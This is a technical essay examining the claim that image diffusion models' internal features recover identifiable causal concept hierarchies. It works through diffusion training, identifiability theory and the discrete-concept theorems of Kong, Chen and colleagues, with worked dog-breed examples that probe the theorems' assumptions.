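# Identified causal concepts in the latents of image diffusion models: the claim and the evidence for it

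## Diffusion models, their latents and the claim about concepts

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. Applied repeatedly to pure noise, it produces a new image. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux work this way. No one defines concepts such as "dog" or "smile" for the network, but researchers have found that they can make a generated face smile by shifting the network's internal activity in a certain direction. This suggests that the network represents something like "smile".

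Some researchers go much further and argue that the internal activity contains the concepts from which the images arose, arranged in a causal hierarchy (a dog's breed above the shape of its eyes). There are theorems about when one can recover such concepts from images alone. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed this reading in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, and Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on a different kind of causal graph in *Beyond the Black Box*. Judging it takes some knowledge of how diffusion models work and care with the word "latent".

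### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts by spoiling images. Let x_0 be a clean image, written as a long list of pixel values, and let n be a list of the same length filled with random draws from a standard normal distribution. The noisy image at step t is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · n

The number a_t starts near 1 and falls to almost 0 at the last step, T. At a_t = 0.5 the image and the noise have equal weight. At a_t = 0.01 the image has weight 0.1 and the noise about 0.995, and a person sees little but static. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, build a_t from single steps. Step t multiplies the previous image by √(1 − β_t) and adds fresh noise of variance β_t, and a_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. The formula therefore gives the image at any noise level directly from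 the clean image, without running the steps in between.

The network receives x_t and t and has to predict n. Its training loss is the average of ‖n − ε(x_t, t)‖² over images, steps and noise draws, where ε stands for the network's output. This is the same task as predicting the clean image, because anyone who has x_t and a guess at the noise can solve the formula for x_0:

predicted x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε(x_t, t)) / √a_t

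The best possible prediction is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) derive in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. At high noise that average is a blur, because a great many images, of dogs and of other things, fit the same noisy image. At low noise little is uncertain except the fine detail. No term in the loss refers to breeds or eyes, so if a network comes to represent breed, it does so because breed helps to predict noise.

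Generation runs in the other direction, starting from pure noise, x_T. At each step the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before to get x_{t−1}. The original method typically takes 1,000 steps. Lai and colleagues note that early steps set the image's global structure and later ones add detail. The interpretation of noise levels as concept levels is based on this observation. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way. DDIM, the deterministic variant, adds none, so x_T alone determines the final image.

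To make the picture follow a text, developers give the network the caption c as an extra input, and its prediction becomes ε(x_t, t, c). Most systems then exaggerate the caption's effect with a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who worked with class labels. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. During generation they combine the two predictions:

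ε_guided = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, t, c) − w · ε(x_t, t)

With w = 0 this is the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger w pushes the image towards whatever distinguishes images with that label from images in general, which raises quality and lowers variety. In a toy example with three overlapping classes, guidance moved each class's probability away from the other two and concentrated it in a smaller region. A guided model departs by design from the distribution of its training images, which is a problem for any theorem that assumes the model reproduces that distribution exactly.

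In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observe that most of the bits in a digital image describe imperceptible detail, and that a diffusion model working on pixels wastes much of its computation on it. They therefore first train an autoencoder, in which an encoder E compresses an image x into a code z = E(x) and a decoder turns the code back into a nearly identical image. Noising and denoising then use the same equations as before, applied to z. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, an image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells with a few numbers in each. The network uses the caption through cross-attention. For each location in its internal representation of the image, it scores the match with each piece of the text and takes in a mixture of the pieces weighted by those scores.

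The denoising network in that system is a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, reduces the input to a small grid with many channels, and its second half enlarges the grid again. Skip connections carry finer detail directly from the first half to the second. This encoder is separate from the autoencoder's, which runs before the U-Net. Newer generators often use a transformer instead. The one in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) still operates on an autoencoder's code, but with more numbers per cell, because the autoencoder's fidelity limits the quality of the generated images.

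### Five things that go by the name "latent"

In statistics a latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes but that helps to generate what people do observe. The literature on diffusion models uses the word for that, and also for at least five objects one can simply read out of a computer's memory:

- The starting noise, x_T. Under deterministic sampling it fixes the whole image, so one can treat it as the image's latent representation, as Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, explain. Its entries are independent random draws, as many as the image has values.
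- The noisy image, x_t, at some step along the way. This is "the latent space" in Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*.
- The autoencoder's code, z, which gave latent diffusion its name.
- The bottleneck features, h_t, meaning the activations at the U-Net's narrowest layer at step t. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, named this h-space and reported that edits made there behave consistently from one step to another.
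- Sparse features, which a second, much smaller network computes from the activations.

Calling the noisy images latents can easily mislead. A diffusion model is a latent-variable model in the textbook sense, and Lai and colleagues show that it fits the template of a hierarchical one, with x_1 to x_T as its layers of latents. But the "encoder" that produces those layers is a fixed noising process, not a learned one, and every layer is as large as the data. Every diffusion model therefore has "a hierarchy of latent variables" by construction, and in this sense the phrase has nothing to do with concepts such as breeds or eyes.

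Bottleneck features are a better place to look for concepts. Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck features of two generated faces at every step without changing the random noise. High-level traits such as gender were exchanged, while the backgrounds stayed the same. The features therefore carry much of a picture's meaning but don't fully specify the picture, because some information bypasses them through the skip connections. Each denoising step also has its own set of features, and these sets overlap heavily. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) sampled six steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that a linear prediction from the previous sampled step accounts for 67% of the variance in the later activations.

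Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder. Given an activation vector v, it computes

f = S(W_enc · v + b_enc), and then v ≈ W_dec · f + b_dec

where S keeps only a few entries of f and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the hope is that each direction stands for something a person can name. Yeung and colleagues used 3,840 features, of which about 50 were active on average at a given position in the image. Such features do have effects. Switching them on and off changes the output of SDXL Turbo in *One-Step is Enough* (2024), and Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, steered Flux 1 with features from its residual stream, the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and add to. The autoencoder's training, though, rewards accurate reconstruction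 with few active features and nothing else.

The claim about concepts concerns the bottleneck features and the sparse features, so results about x_T or x_t neither support nor weaken it. Kong, Chen and colleagues interpret the output of the U-Net's encoder half at each noise level as an estimate of the concepts at one level of the hierarchy. They give the autoencoder's code a secondary role, as a finite set of embeddings for the lowest-level concepts. This role suits only some latent diffusion models, because Rombach and colleagues built one kind of autoencoder with a finite codebook and another with a continuous code. Kong, Xie and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on activations at three steps, 899 (mostly noise), 500 and 100 (mostly image), and treat the resulting features as candidate concepts.

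Either way, the claim equates something in the network with something in the process that made the images, and good pictures do not establish that the two match. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, which deals with video, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) distinguish the true state of a physical system, the diffusion model's representation of a frame, and the frame itself. They point out that a model can generate and predict well even if its internal coordinates match neither the true variables nor the interactions between them.

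### Breed, eyes and fur

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A is among the direct causes of B. Behind each variable stands an equation that computes it from its causes plus some independent influence of its own. For dogs, take

eyes = f(breed, u) and fur = g(breed, v)

with u and v unrelated to each other. Breed is a common cause of eyes and fur, also called a confounder, and it makes them correlate although neither acts on the other. Kong, Chen and colleagues use this very example to motivate a hierarchy: if certain eyes keep turning up with certain fur, a higher-level concept may account for it.

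Some invented numbers help. Suppose half of all dogs are huskies and half are Labradors, that 90% of the huskies and 10% of the Labradors have grey fur, and that 40% of the huskies and none of the Labradors have blue eyes. Overall, 20% of dogs have blue eyes. Among grey dogs the figure is 36%, because nine in ten of them are huskies. Now dye every dog grey. Blue eyes stay at 20%. The dyeing is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, which replaces that variable's equation and deletes the arrows pointing into it. Seeing grey fur is informative about breed, and making fur grey is not. (The literature on image generators can be loose with the word. Kong, Chen and colleagues apply it, in quotation marks, to changing a phrase such as "a dog" to "a big dog" in the prompt.)

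The arrows could also point the other way, from eye and fur colour to breed. Suppose independent coin flips decide whether a dog has blue or brown eyes and grey or yellow fur, and only blue with grey or brown with yellow counts as a breed. Breed is then a common effect, or collider, of the two colours. Across all four combinations, eye colour and fur colour are unrelated. But if a photo collection contains only dogs of a recognised breed, eye colour predicts fur colour perfectly within it. Selecting cases by the value of a common effect has made its causes dependent. Kong, Xie and colleagues build their hierarchy out of such selection effects. Wheels, a frame and handlebars count as a bicycle only in the right arrangement, so on their account the whole is an effect of its parts.

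Both graphs produce a correlation between eyes and fur, so the correlation cannot distinguish them, but interventions can. Dyeing the fur leaves the breed unchanged if breed is the cause, and may change it if breed is the effect. Forcing a change of breed alters the eyes and fur in the first graph but not in the collider graph. Video also helps because a cause comes before its effect, and Sandilya and colleagues use this by allowing arrows only from one moment to the next. A still photograph doesn't show this order. The two main statements of the claim share several authors but draw their arrows in opposite directions, which is a little disconcerting.

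### The claim as a chain

Taken apart, the claim needs five things to be true.

1. Images come from a concept hierarchy. The real process behind photographs of dogs has variables such as breed and eye shape, standing in causal relations, with the pixels at the bottom. This is an assumption about the world. It has some plausibility: Sclocchi and colleagues divide a picture of a snow leopard into head and paws, the head into ears, eyes and mouth, and those into edges. A division into parts is not yet a causal graph, however.
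2. That hierarchy is identifiable from the data. Any model that meets the stated assumptions and fits the images must then contain the same concepts, up to some harmless relabelling. The theorems belong here. They need the data to vary enough, and Kong, Xie and colleagues give the example of knights and horses: if the two always appear together, a model will learn them as one fused concept.
3. A trained diffusion model satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Kong, Chen and colleagues are frank that they connect the two only intuitively, and that their theory gives no direct guarantee for latent diffusion.
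4. An extraction tool finds the variables. Even if the network encodes breed and eye shape faithfully, somebody has to locate them among its activations, and a sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features or blend two into one.
5. The arrows between the extracted variables are causal. A graph drawn from correlations between features could reflect a common cause, a selection effect, or merely the fact that each denoising step computes its activations from the output of the step before.

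Evidence for one link gives little support to the others. If a feature reliably turns eyes blue, it influences the output, but this could happen even in a network whose features match no true concept. Similarly, a proof of identifiability could be correct but apply to a class of models that doesn't include Stable Diffusion.

If every step of the argument holds, a feature can be trusted to stand for a single concept. Suppose someone looks at a few dozen pictures in which a feature is active and finds that it seems to stand for blue eyes. Without identifiability, it might equally be a blend of blue eyes and grey fur that happens to look like blue eyes alone in those pictures, and a second tool that fits the activations just as well might divide them into different features. Identifiability rules out the blend, so turning the feature down should change the eyes and leave the fur as it was. The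 causal arrows also predict which other features an edit should change. If breed is the common cause of eyes and fur, editing breed should change both, while editing fur should leave breed and eyes alone. This matters most when people want to remove something from a generator. Kong, Xie and colleagues test their features by suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 while trying to keep ordinary pictures intact, reasoning that identified concepts should be individually controllable. But passing such a test does not show that a feature is identified, since a feature can pass without being one of the variables that generated the data.

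## Why fitting the images does not fix the latent variables

A model can reproduce the distribution of dog photographs perfectly and still have the wrong latent variables, because many different sets of latent variables produce the same photographs. Neither more photographs nor a bigger network solves this problem, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. It is normal for models as flexible as neural networks.

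### What it means to recover a variable

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as a set of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters. The model is identifiable if

P_θ1(x) = P_θ2(x) for every x implies θ1 = θ2

A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, the long-run share of heads is θ, so the model is identifiable. A computer could instead simulate the coin by drawing z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads whenever z is at least 0. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. More tosses or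 a better estimation method can't distinguish these settings, because the model gives both the same chance of heads.

The learned latent variables don't need to equal the true ones exactly. It doesn't matter whether the learned variable for eye colour comes third or seventh in the list, or whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Researchers therefore use looser criteria for whether the learned variables, z, match the true variables, s.

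- Component-wise identifiability means z_i = φ_i(s_π(i)), where π reorders the variables and each φ_i is an invertible function of a single variable. One learned variable then follows eye colour and nothing else.
- Block-wise identifiability means z_B = φ(s_B), where φ is an invertible function of a whole group B. Two learned variables might then contain everything about eye colour and fur colour, and nothing else, while each of them depends on both colours.

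Anyone who wants a single feature to stand for a single concept needs the component-wise version.

Researchers can score a learned representation when they know the true variables, usually because they simulated them. Sandilya and colleagues use two scores. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they compute the absolute correlation between every true and every learned variable, pair the variables one-to-one to maximize the total correlation, and average over the pairs. For R-squared, they train a linear or nonlinear regression to predict each true variable s from the learned ones, and compute 1 − Var(s − prediction) / Var(s).

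The two can disagree badly. Let s1 and s2 be independent with variance 1, and suppose a model learns

z1 = (s1 + s2)/√2 and z2 = (s2 − s1)/√2

A regression on the learned variables recovers both factors exactly (s1 is (z1 − z2)/√2), so R-squared is 1. But each learned variable has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each true factor, so the MCC is 0.71. The gap widens with more factors: when 64 are mixed in equal parts, with weights of plus or minus 1/8, the MCC falls to 0.125 while R-squared stays at 1.

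Neither score matches its definition exactly. R-squared checks whether the learned variables keep all the information about the factors, so an unaltered copy of the image would pass whenever the image determines the factors. The MCC uses linear correlation, so if s is normally distributed, z = s³ scores only 0.77 even though it is an acceptable relabelling. The MCC can also be high when the learned variables mix factors. If each learned variable is 60% one factor and 40% the other, the MCC is 0.83 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9. Concepts in a hierarchy are correlated, so a high MCC is weaker evidence there that the learned variables separate them.

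### Rotating the latents without changing the data

The oldest example comes from factor analysis. Let x = A·s, where s is a list of independent standard normal factors and A is a matrix that mixes them. The density of s is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the whole cloud of points leaves its distribution unchanged. For any rotation R,

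x = A·s = (A·R⁻¹)·(R·s)

The rotated factors R·s are also independent standard normals, and with the mixing matrix A·R⁻¹ they produce the same x. Counting parameters shows the same ambiguity. Apart from its mean, a two-dimensional normal distribution has three free parameters (two variances and a covariance), whereas A has four, which leaves one, the rotation angle, undetermined.

With linear mixing, the problem disappears if the factors are not normal. Two independent uniform factors fill a square, and rotating the square makes its coordinates dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this by searching for the unmixing that makes the outputs independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues recount that mathematicians proved in the 1950s that this recovers the factors, up to their order and scale.

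But pixels are not a linear mixture of breed and lighting. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; full treatment 1999), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. Darmois found the underlying trick in 1952. For example, people's heights and weights are dependent. If we keep the height and replace the weight by its percentile among people of the same height, that percentile is uniformly distributed at every height. It is therefore independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. So height and relative weight qualify as independent components, but so do weight and relative height, and we could also start from any smooth mixture of the two. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call this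 absurd, because any observed variable could count as a component if independence were the only criterion. Assuming that the factors have a particular non-normal distribution doesn't help, because a function of one variable can stretch any continuous distribution into any other.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) used the argument against a popular research programme that aimed to learn, without labels, representations in which each coordinate follows one factor. The paper's construction works for any number of independent factors with a density. With two factors, for example, one slider could set how blue a dog's eyes are and another how grey its fur is, each uniform between 0 and 1. The example starts with a dog at (0.9, 0.5).

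1. Replace each slider value by the standard normal value with the same percentile, which gives (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, −0.91).
3. Turn both numbers back into percentiles, which gives (0.82, 0.18).

The new sliders are again independent and uniform, and every dog has exactly one setting on them. But moving either one changes both eyes and fur. A generator that undoes the three steps and then draws the dog produces the same photographs in the same proportions as the original. A learner with only the photographs cannot determine which pair of sliders is the real one, and each different angle gives another pair.

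The theorem assumes independent factors, but concepts in a hierarchy are dependent, which makes the problem worse, if anything. When a model permits any kind of dependence among its latents, every invertible remixing of them fits the images as well as the original, unless a causal graph or some other restriction rules it out.

The task may still be possible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, points out that the theorem does not account for any structure that real data may have, and that a model might naturally settle on the true factors. Any preference for the true factors would have to come from the architecture or the training method, because other factors would fit the data equally well.

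Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, using six methods and 50 random seeds on seven data sets of mostly toy-like images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Measures that don't need labels, such as the reconstruction error, didn't reliably show which models had separated the factors. Even when the researchers used labels to choose the best settings on one data set, those settings did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time on another data set with another measure. These autoencoders were much smaller than Stable Diffusion and trained on simpler images, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to it. But the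 same practical problem remains, because without labels a researcher can't tell whether a training run separated the factors or mixed them together.

### What a diffusion model does with two mixed factors

Diffusion models do have one kind of uniqueness that these autoencoders lack. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that a deterministic path can replace the random noising process while keeping the same distribution of images at every noise level. With time suitably rescaled, the path follows the probability-flow equation

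dx/dt = −[x + ∇ log p_t(x)]

Here p_t is the density of noisy images at time t, and its gradient, which the network estimates, points towards more probable images. Solving the equation forwards from a clean image to time T gives a noise code x_T, and solving it backwards returns the image. (DDIM sampling is a discrete-step version.) The noising process has no trainable parts, so with perfect estimates of the gradient, the code for a given image depends only on the data distribution. Song and colleagues call the code "uniquely identifiable" for this reason. To check this, they trained two networks, one with twice as many layers per resolution as the other, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set. For 16 images, the two networks' codes were close in every dimension.

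A unique code can still be the wrong one. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact solution of the equation for normally distributed data with mean m and covariance Σ, in which the code is Σ^(−1/2)·(x − m). The equation rescales the points along each principal axis of the data until their variance is 1, without rotating them.

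Now take two independent standard normal factors and mix them with A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]:

x1 = 2·s1 + s2 and x2 = s2

The covariance of x is Σ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]], and Σ^(−1/2) is approximately [[0.474, −0.158], [−0.158, 1.107]]. Multiplying it by x gives the code:

c1 = 0.949·s1 + 0.316·s2

c2 = −0.316·s1 + 0.949·s2

These are the true factors rotated by about 18.4 degrees, so raising s1 alone changes both coordinates of the code. R-squared is 1 and the MCC is 0.949.

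The MCC of 0.949 is close to 1 only by luck. Suppose the real mixing had been x1 = 1.342·s1 + 1.789·s2 and x2 = −0.447·s1 + 0.894·s2. The covariance is again [[5, 1], [1, 1]], so the data have the same distribution and an ideal diffusion model computes the same code. But that code is now the factors rotated by 45 degrees, and the MCC is 0.71. Two networks trained separately on these data could produce codes that agree to several decimals without showing which mixing was real. Agreement between the codes of independently trained diffusion models is therefore evidence of good training, but little evidence that the models found the true variables.

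For normally distributed data, the code is the optimal transport map, which turns the data into standard normal noise while moving the points by the smallest total squared distance. Real images are not normally distributed, but the code seems to behave in much the same way. Khrulkov and colleagues suspected that the result holds at least approximately for other distributions. They drew 100 random densities in each of two, three and seven dimensions, and the total squared distance under the diffusion code exceeded the minimum by less than one part in 10^14. Two mathematicians have found a case where the diffusion code and the optimal map differ, so the match is not exact in general. Moving the points as little as possible keeps the code close to the pixels. When Khrulkov and colleagues decoded the same noise with models trained separately on cats, dogs and wild animals, the pictures tended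 to share pose and texture.

To the extent that the code is a least-distance map, it would not recover the factors even if they were non-normal, although ICA could then separate them. The matrix of derivatives of such a map is always symmetric, but undoing the first mixing above requires an asymmetric matrix, because s1 = (x1 − x2)/2 depends on both measurements and s2 = x2 depends on only one.

The activations inside the network, where the concepts are supposed to be, are even less constrained than the noise code. The training loss constrains the network's output, but networks with different internal activations can produce the same output.

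### Ways to make the variables identifiable

Any proof that the latent variables can be identified has to use information beyond the images or rule out some of the models that fit them. This includes the proofs of the two theorems about concept hierarchies, from Kong, Chen and colleagues and from Kong, Xie and colleagues.

One option is an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or a time index, that changes the distribution of the factors. In the example, suppose that under a second label the variance of s1 rises to 4 while that of s2 stays at 1. If the encoding from the first label is kept, the code has covariance [[3.7, −0.9], [−0.9, 1.3]]. Its coordinates are now correlated, and undoing the 18.4-degree rotation makes them independent under both labels. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would only have grown, and the angle would have remained unknown. The theorems therefore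 require that u affect the different factors in sufficiently different ways.

The nonlinear proof, which Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, gets rid of the mixing function by subtraction. Assume that the factors are independent once u is known and that each has a log-density of the form

log p(s_i | u) = b_i(s_i) + λ_i(u)·q_i(s_i) + a constant

The log-density of an image is the sum of these terms plus a term for how the mixing function stretches space. That stretching term and the b_i don't depend on u, so subtracting the log-density under a reference label u_0 removes them. The difference is the sum of (λ_i(u) − λ_i(u_0))·q_i(s_i) over the factors, plus a constant. Another model that fits the data under every label must give the same difference for each image. If there are more labels than factors, and the labels vary enough, solving these equations shows that the other model's q functions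 are linear combinations of the true ones. Linear ICA then separates them if the factors are also independent overall. In the simplest models this recovers only the square of each factor, so its sign is lost. Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen generalised the result in 2020 and removed the need for overall independence.

These conditions are hard to meet for photographs. A thousand concepts would need more than a thousand labels or captions with different effects. The independence assumption is also a problem, because even given the caption "a dog", eye colour and fur colour still depend on each other through breed. Video is easier because the previous moment can supply part of the information that labels or captions would otherwise have to provide. Sandilya and colleagues state a version of the theorem in which the variables can depend on one another over time, as long as their next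 values are independent given the present state and any outside controls. This version also assumes that the diffusion representation preserves the whole state.

Another option is to restrict the mixing function, for instance by sparsity, where each factor affects only some of the measurements. In the example, suppose one factor affects only one of the two measurements. Of the infinitely many possible mixings, only two then remain, up to order and sign: the original, and x1 = 2.236·s1 with x2 = 0.447·s1 + 0.894·s2. Choosing between them requires further knowledge, such as which measurement depends on a single factor. Sparsity is plausible for eye colour, which affects few pixels, but much less so for lighting. Restrictions can also be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of the mixing function must be orthogonal everywhere, only linear mixings remain.

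Interventions are more informative. In the example, if s2 is held fixed, x moves only along the direction (2, 0), and if s1 is held fixed, it moves only along (1, 1). Together these directions reveal the mixing. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) report that, under weak further assumptions, one intervention on each latent variable is enough to determine the variables and the causal model that connects them. But they doubt that anyone can supply so many, because the number of factors behind natural images may be intractably large and some concepts, such as psychological traits, are impossible to manipulate. An ordinary collection of photographs contains no labelled interventions.

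Rajendran and colleagues therefore pursue a weaker goal. They write an image as X = f(Z), where f is injective and differentiable but otherwise arbitrary, and they don't require Z to contain the true causes of anything. A simple concept is a direction a in the space of Z, and its value in an image is the projection a·Z. Redness could be one such direction. This definition fits well with the observation that many networks seem to represent concepts as directions. Instead of interventions, they use filtered data sets. To make one, someone might go through a large collection of images and keep those that look dark red, with some error allowed. They prove that n + 2 such data sets, if diverse enough, can identify n concepts, however many factors Z has.

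The method requires someone to choose the concepts beforehand and collect examples of them, so it cannot discover an unknown hierarchy. It also does not recover the causal arrows, because picking out the grey dogs in a collection does not show what would change if dogs were dyed grey.

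## Recovering a hierarchy of discrete concepts

Kong, Chen and colleagues try to recover concepts that nobody has listed beforehand, and the hierarchy above them, from unlabelled images alone. Their most useful assumption is that concepts are discrete. One can rotate a pair of continuous variables through any angle, so there are infinitely many ways to mix them. But two concepts with two states each have only four combinations, which can be relabelled in 24 ways. Eight of these relabellings only rename states or swap the two concepts. The other 16 mix the concepts, so the theory still has to exclude them.

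The model is

x = g(d, c)

where x is the image, d is a list of discrete concepts such as eye colour and ear shape, and c is a list of continuous attributes such as size, lighting and camera angle. Higher concepts z, such as breed, are discrete too. They affect the image only through d, and they explain why the concepts in d depend on one another. The image consists of observed variables x_1 to x_n, which one can think of as patches, and each concept in d affects some patches and perhaps not others. Recovery runs from the bottom up: the joint state of d, then the separate concepts in d, then z. The theory does not attempt to identify c.

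### One surface for each combination of concepts

Images of a dog with blue eyes and grey fur that differ only in the dog's size, the lighting and the angle form a surface in the space of all possible images. Images of a dog with brown eyes and grey fur form another surface. According to the first half of Theorem 4.4, these surfaces reveal the joint state of d if three conditions hold.

The function g must be invertible, meaning that two different settings of d and c never produce the same image. Surfaces that belong to different concepts then never cross. Kong, Chen and colleagues argue that images have enough pixels to meet this condition, since a picture of a dog usually shows its breed, shape and colour, as well as the lighting. But a photograph of a dog from behind does not show its eye colour, and one taken in the dark shows nothing.

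The attributes c must also range over a single connected region, and g must be continuous in c, with a continuous inverse, so that each surface is in one piece. If every dog in a collection appeared either at noon or under a flash, with no lighting in between, each surface would split into two pieces, and a learner would treat the lighting as another discrete concept.

Finally, the region for c must be closed, which is supposed to guarantee a gap between the surfaces. The proof then considers a second model that satisfies the same conditions and fits the data. This model can't split one true surface between two of its states, because that would divide a connected surface into two separated parts. It also can't put two true surfaces into one state, because that state's surface would have to cross the gap, and the model would generate images that never occur. So each true combination of concepts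 matches exactly one learned combination.

The stated conditions don't guarantee the gap. Let c take any value from 0 upwards, and let the "image" be a single number x, equal to c/(1 + c) in state 1 and 1 + c/(1 + c) in state 2. State 1 covers the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and state 2 covers those from 1 up to but not including 2, so the states touch without overlapping. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, a model that puts the boundary at 0.5 fits the data just as well and meets every stated condition. Requiring the range of c to be bounded as well as closed repairs the argument, and this is a small change because sizes and light levels in photographs have limits.

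I worry more about whether real concepts leave gaps. Eye colour runs from blue through grey to brown, and a crossbreed can be any proportion husky. If images between two concepts exist, the surfaces join. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the full distribution of images. It holds however narrow the gap is, but someone with a finite collection has to find the surfaces by clustering and can easily miss narrow gaps.

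A newer result does not rely on gaps. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) studies binary hidden variables whose effects on the observations can be noisy and overlap. It proves that the hidden variables are identifiable except for a negligible set of parameter values. The proof requires the observations to be independent of each other once the hidden variables are known, and to have distributions from known families. Two patches of a dog lit by the same lamp would violate the independence requirement, because their brightness rises and falls together whatever the dog looks like.

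### From combinations to single concepts

Knowing which surface an image lies on is like knowing that a dog is of type 3 out of 4 without knowing which part of "type 3" is eye colour. To separate these parts, Kong, Chen and colleagues use a method from *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021). A mixture oracle is an imaginary device that takes any set of patches and returns the distributions that are mixed together in it, with their weights. Once the surfaces are known, they provide this information.

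Suppose eye colour and fur colour have two states each, and consider three patches. The eye patch shows only eye colour, the face patch shows both colours, and the body patch shows only fur colour. The oracle finds two versions of the eye patch, four of the face patch and two of the body patch. Any two patches together have four versions, and so do all three. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns these counts into numbers of binary concepts, and subtraction shows how many concepts two patches share:

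- eye and face: 1 + 2 − 2 = 1
- face and body: 2 + 1 − 2 = 1
- eye and body: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0

So one binary concept affects the eye and face patches, and another affects the face and body patches. Two types of dog with the same body patch differ only in eye colour, and two types with the same eye patch differ only in fur colour. The learner can now distinguish all four types by their values for the two concepts.

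The method requires that the set of patches one concept affects not be a subset of the patches another concept affects. Without the eye patch, the example fails this condition, because eye colour affects only the face, where fur colour is also visible. Kivva and colleagues construct a case of this kind. Adapted to dogs, suppose grey bodies occur with face A in 1/9 of the pictures and face B in 2/9, and yellow bodies occur with face C in 2/9 and face D in 4/9. If A and C are the blue-eyed faces, a third of the grey dogs and a third of the yellow dogs have blue eyes, so the two colours are independent. If A and D are the blue-eyed faces, the proportions are one third and two thirds, so the colours are dependent. Both models produce exactly the same pictures. A person could tell which model is right by looking at the eyes, but the theorem does not use visual resemblance, because g can be almost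 any function.

Kong, Chen and colleagues expect photographs to meet the subset condition because the lowest-level concepts are features such as ears and eyes, which seldom overlap. This is plausible when the objects are aligned, as in passport photos. In an ordinary collection, a dog can stand anywhere in the frame, so its eye colour and ear shape can each affect almost any patch. Global concepts are a problem even for aligned objects. If "cartoon style" is one of the concepts in d, it affects every patch, so every other concept's patches are a subset of its own and the condition fails. The condition doesn't seem to be specific to one proof. Zhang and colleagues also need it, and they construct a model without it that is not identifiable even though their other requirement on the links between hidden and observed variables holds.

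The theory also requires "no twins", meaning that no two hidden variables may have exactly the same neighbours in the graph. If collar colour and tag shape affected the same patches and had the same causes, nobody could distinguish two binary concepts from one concept with four states. A further condition, "maximality", means that a hidden variable must be split into several whenever this creates no twins.

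Non-degeneracy is much more restrictive than it sounds. Every combination of concepts, high and low, must have a positive probability, and every variable must respond differently to every combination of its direct causes. The huskies and Labradors of the earlier example already break this rule, because none of the Labradors had blue eyes. The trouble is general, since abstract concepts tend to exclude details. Kivva and colleagues give an example that fits a dog and its collar. Half of the pictures show no dog, a quarter show a dog without a collar, and a quarter show a dog with one. One patch reveals whether there is a dog and another whether there is a collar. Three models fit these data equally well:

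- a single concept with three states
- two independent coin flips, for dog and for collar, where the second leaves no trace if there is no dog
- two dependent concepts, where a collar never occurs without a dog

None of the three is admissible under the version of non-degeneracy that Kong, Chen and colleagues use. Each patch has two versions, so the pair should have two versions if the patches share one binary concept and four if they don't, but it has three. The theory doesn't cover this case. That is an awkward gap, because a detail that exists only when the object does is about the most ordinary kind of hierarchy.

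The theory also assumes that c is exogenous, meaning that it does not depend on the concepts. But size depends on breed, since Great Danes are bigger than terriers. One could use size relative to the breed instead, but breed would then act directly on every patch that size affects, and the model allows only the lowest-level concepts to do that.

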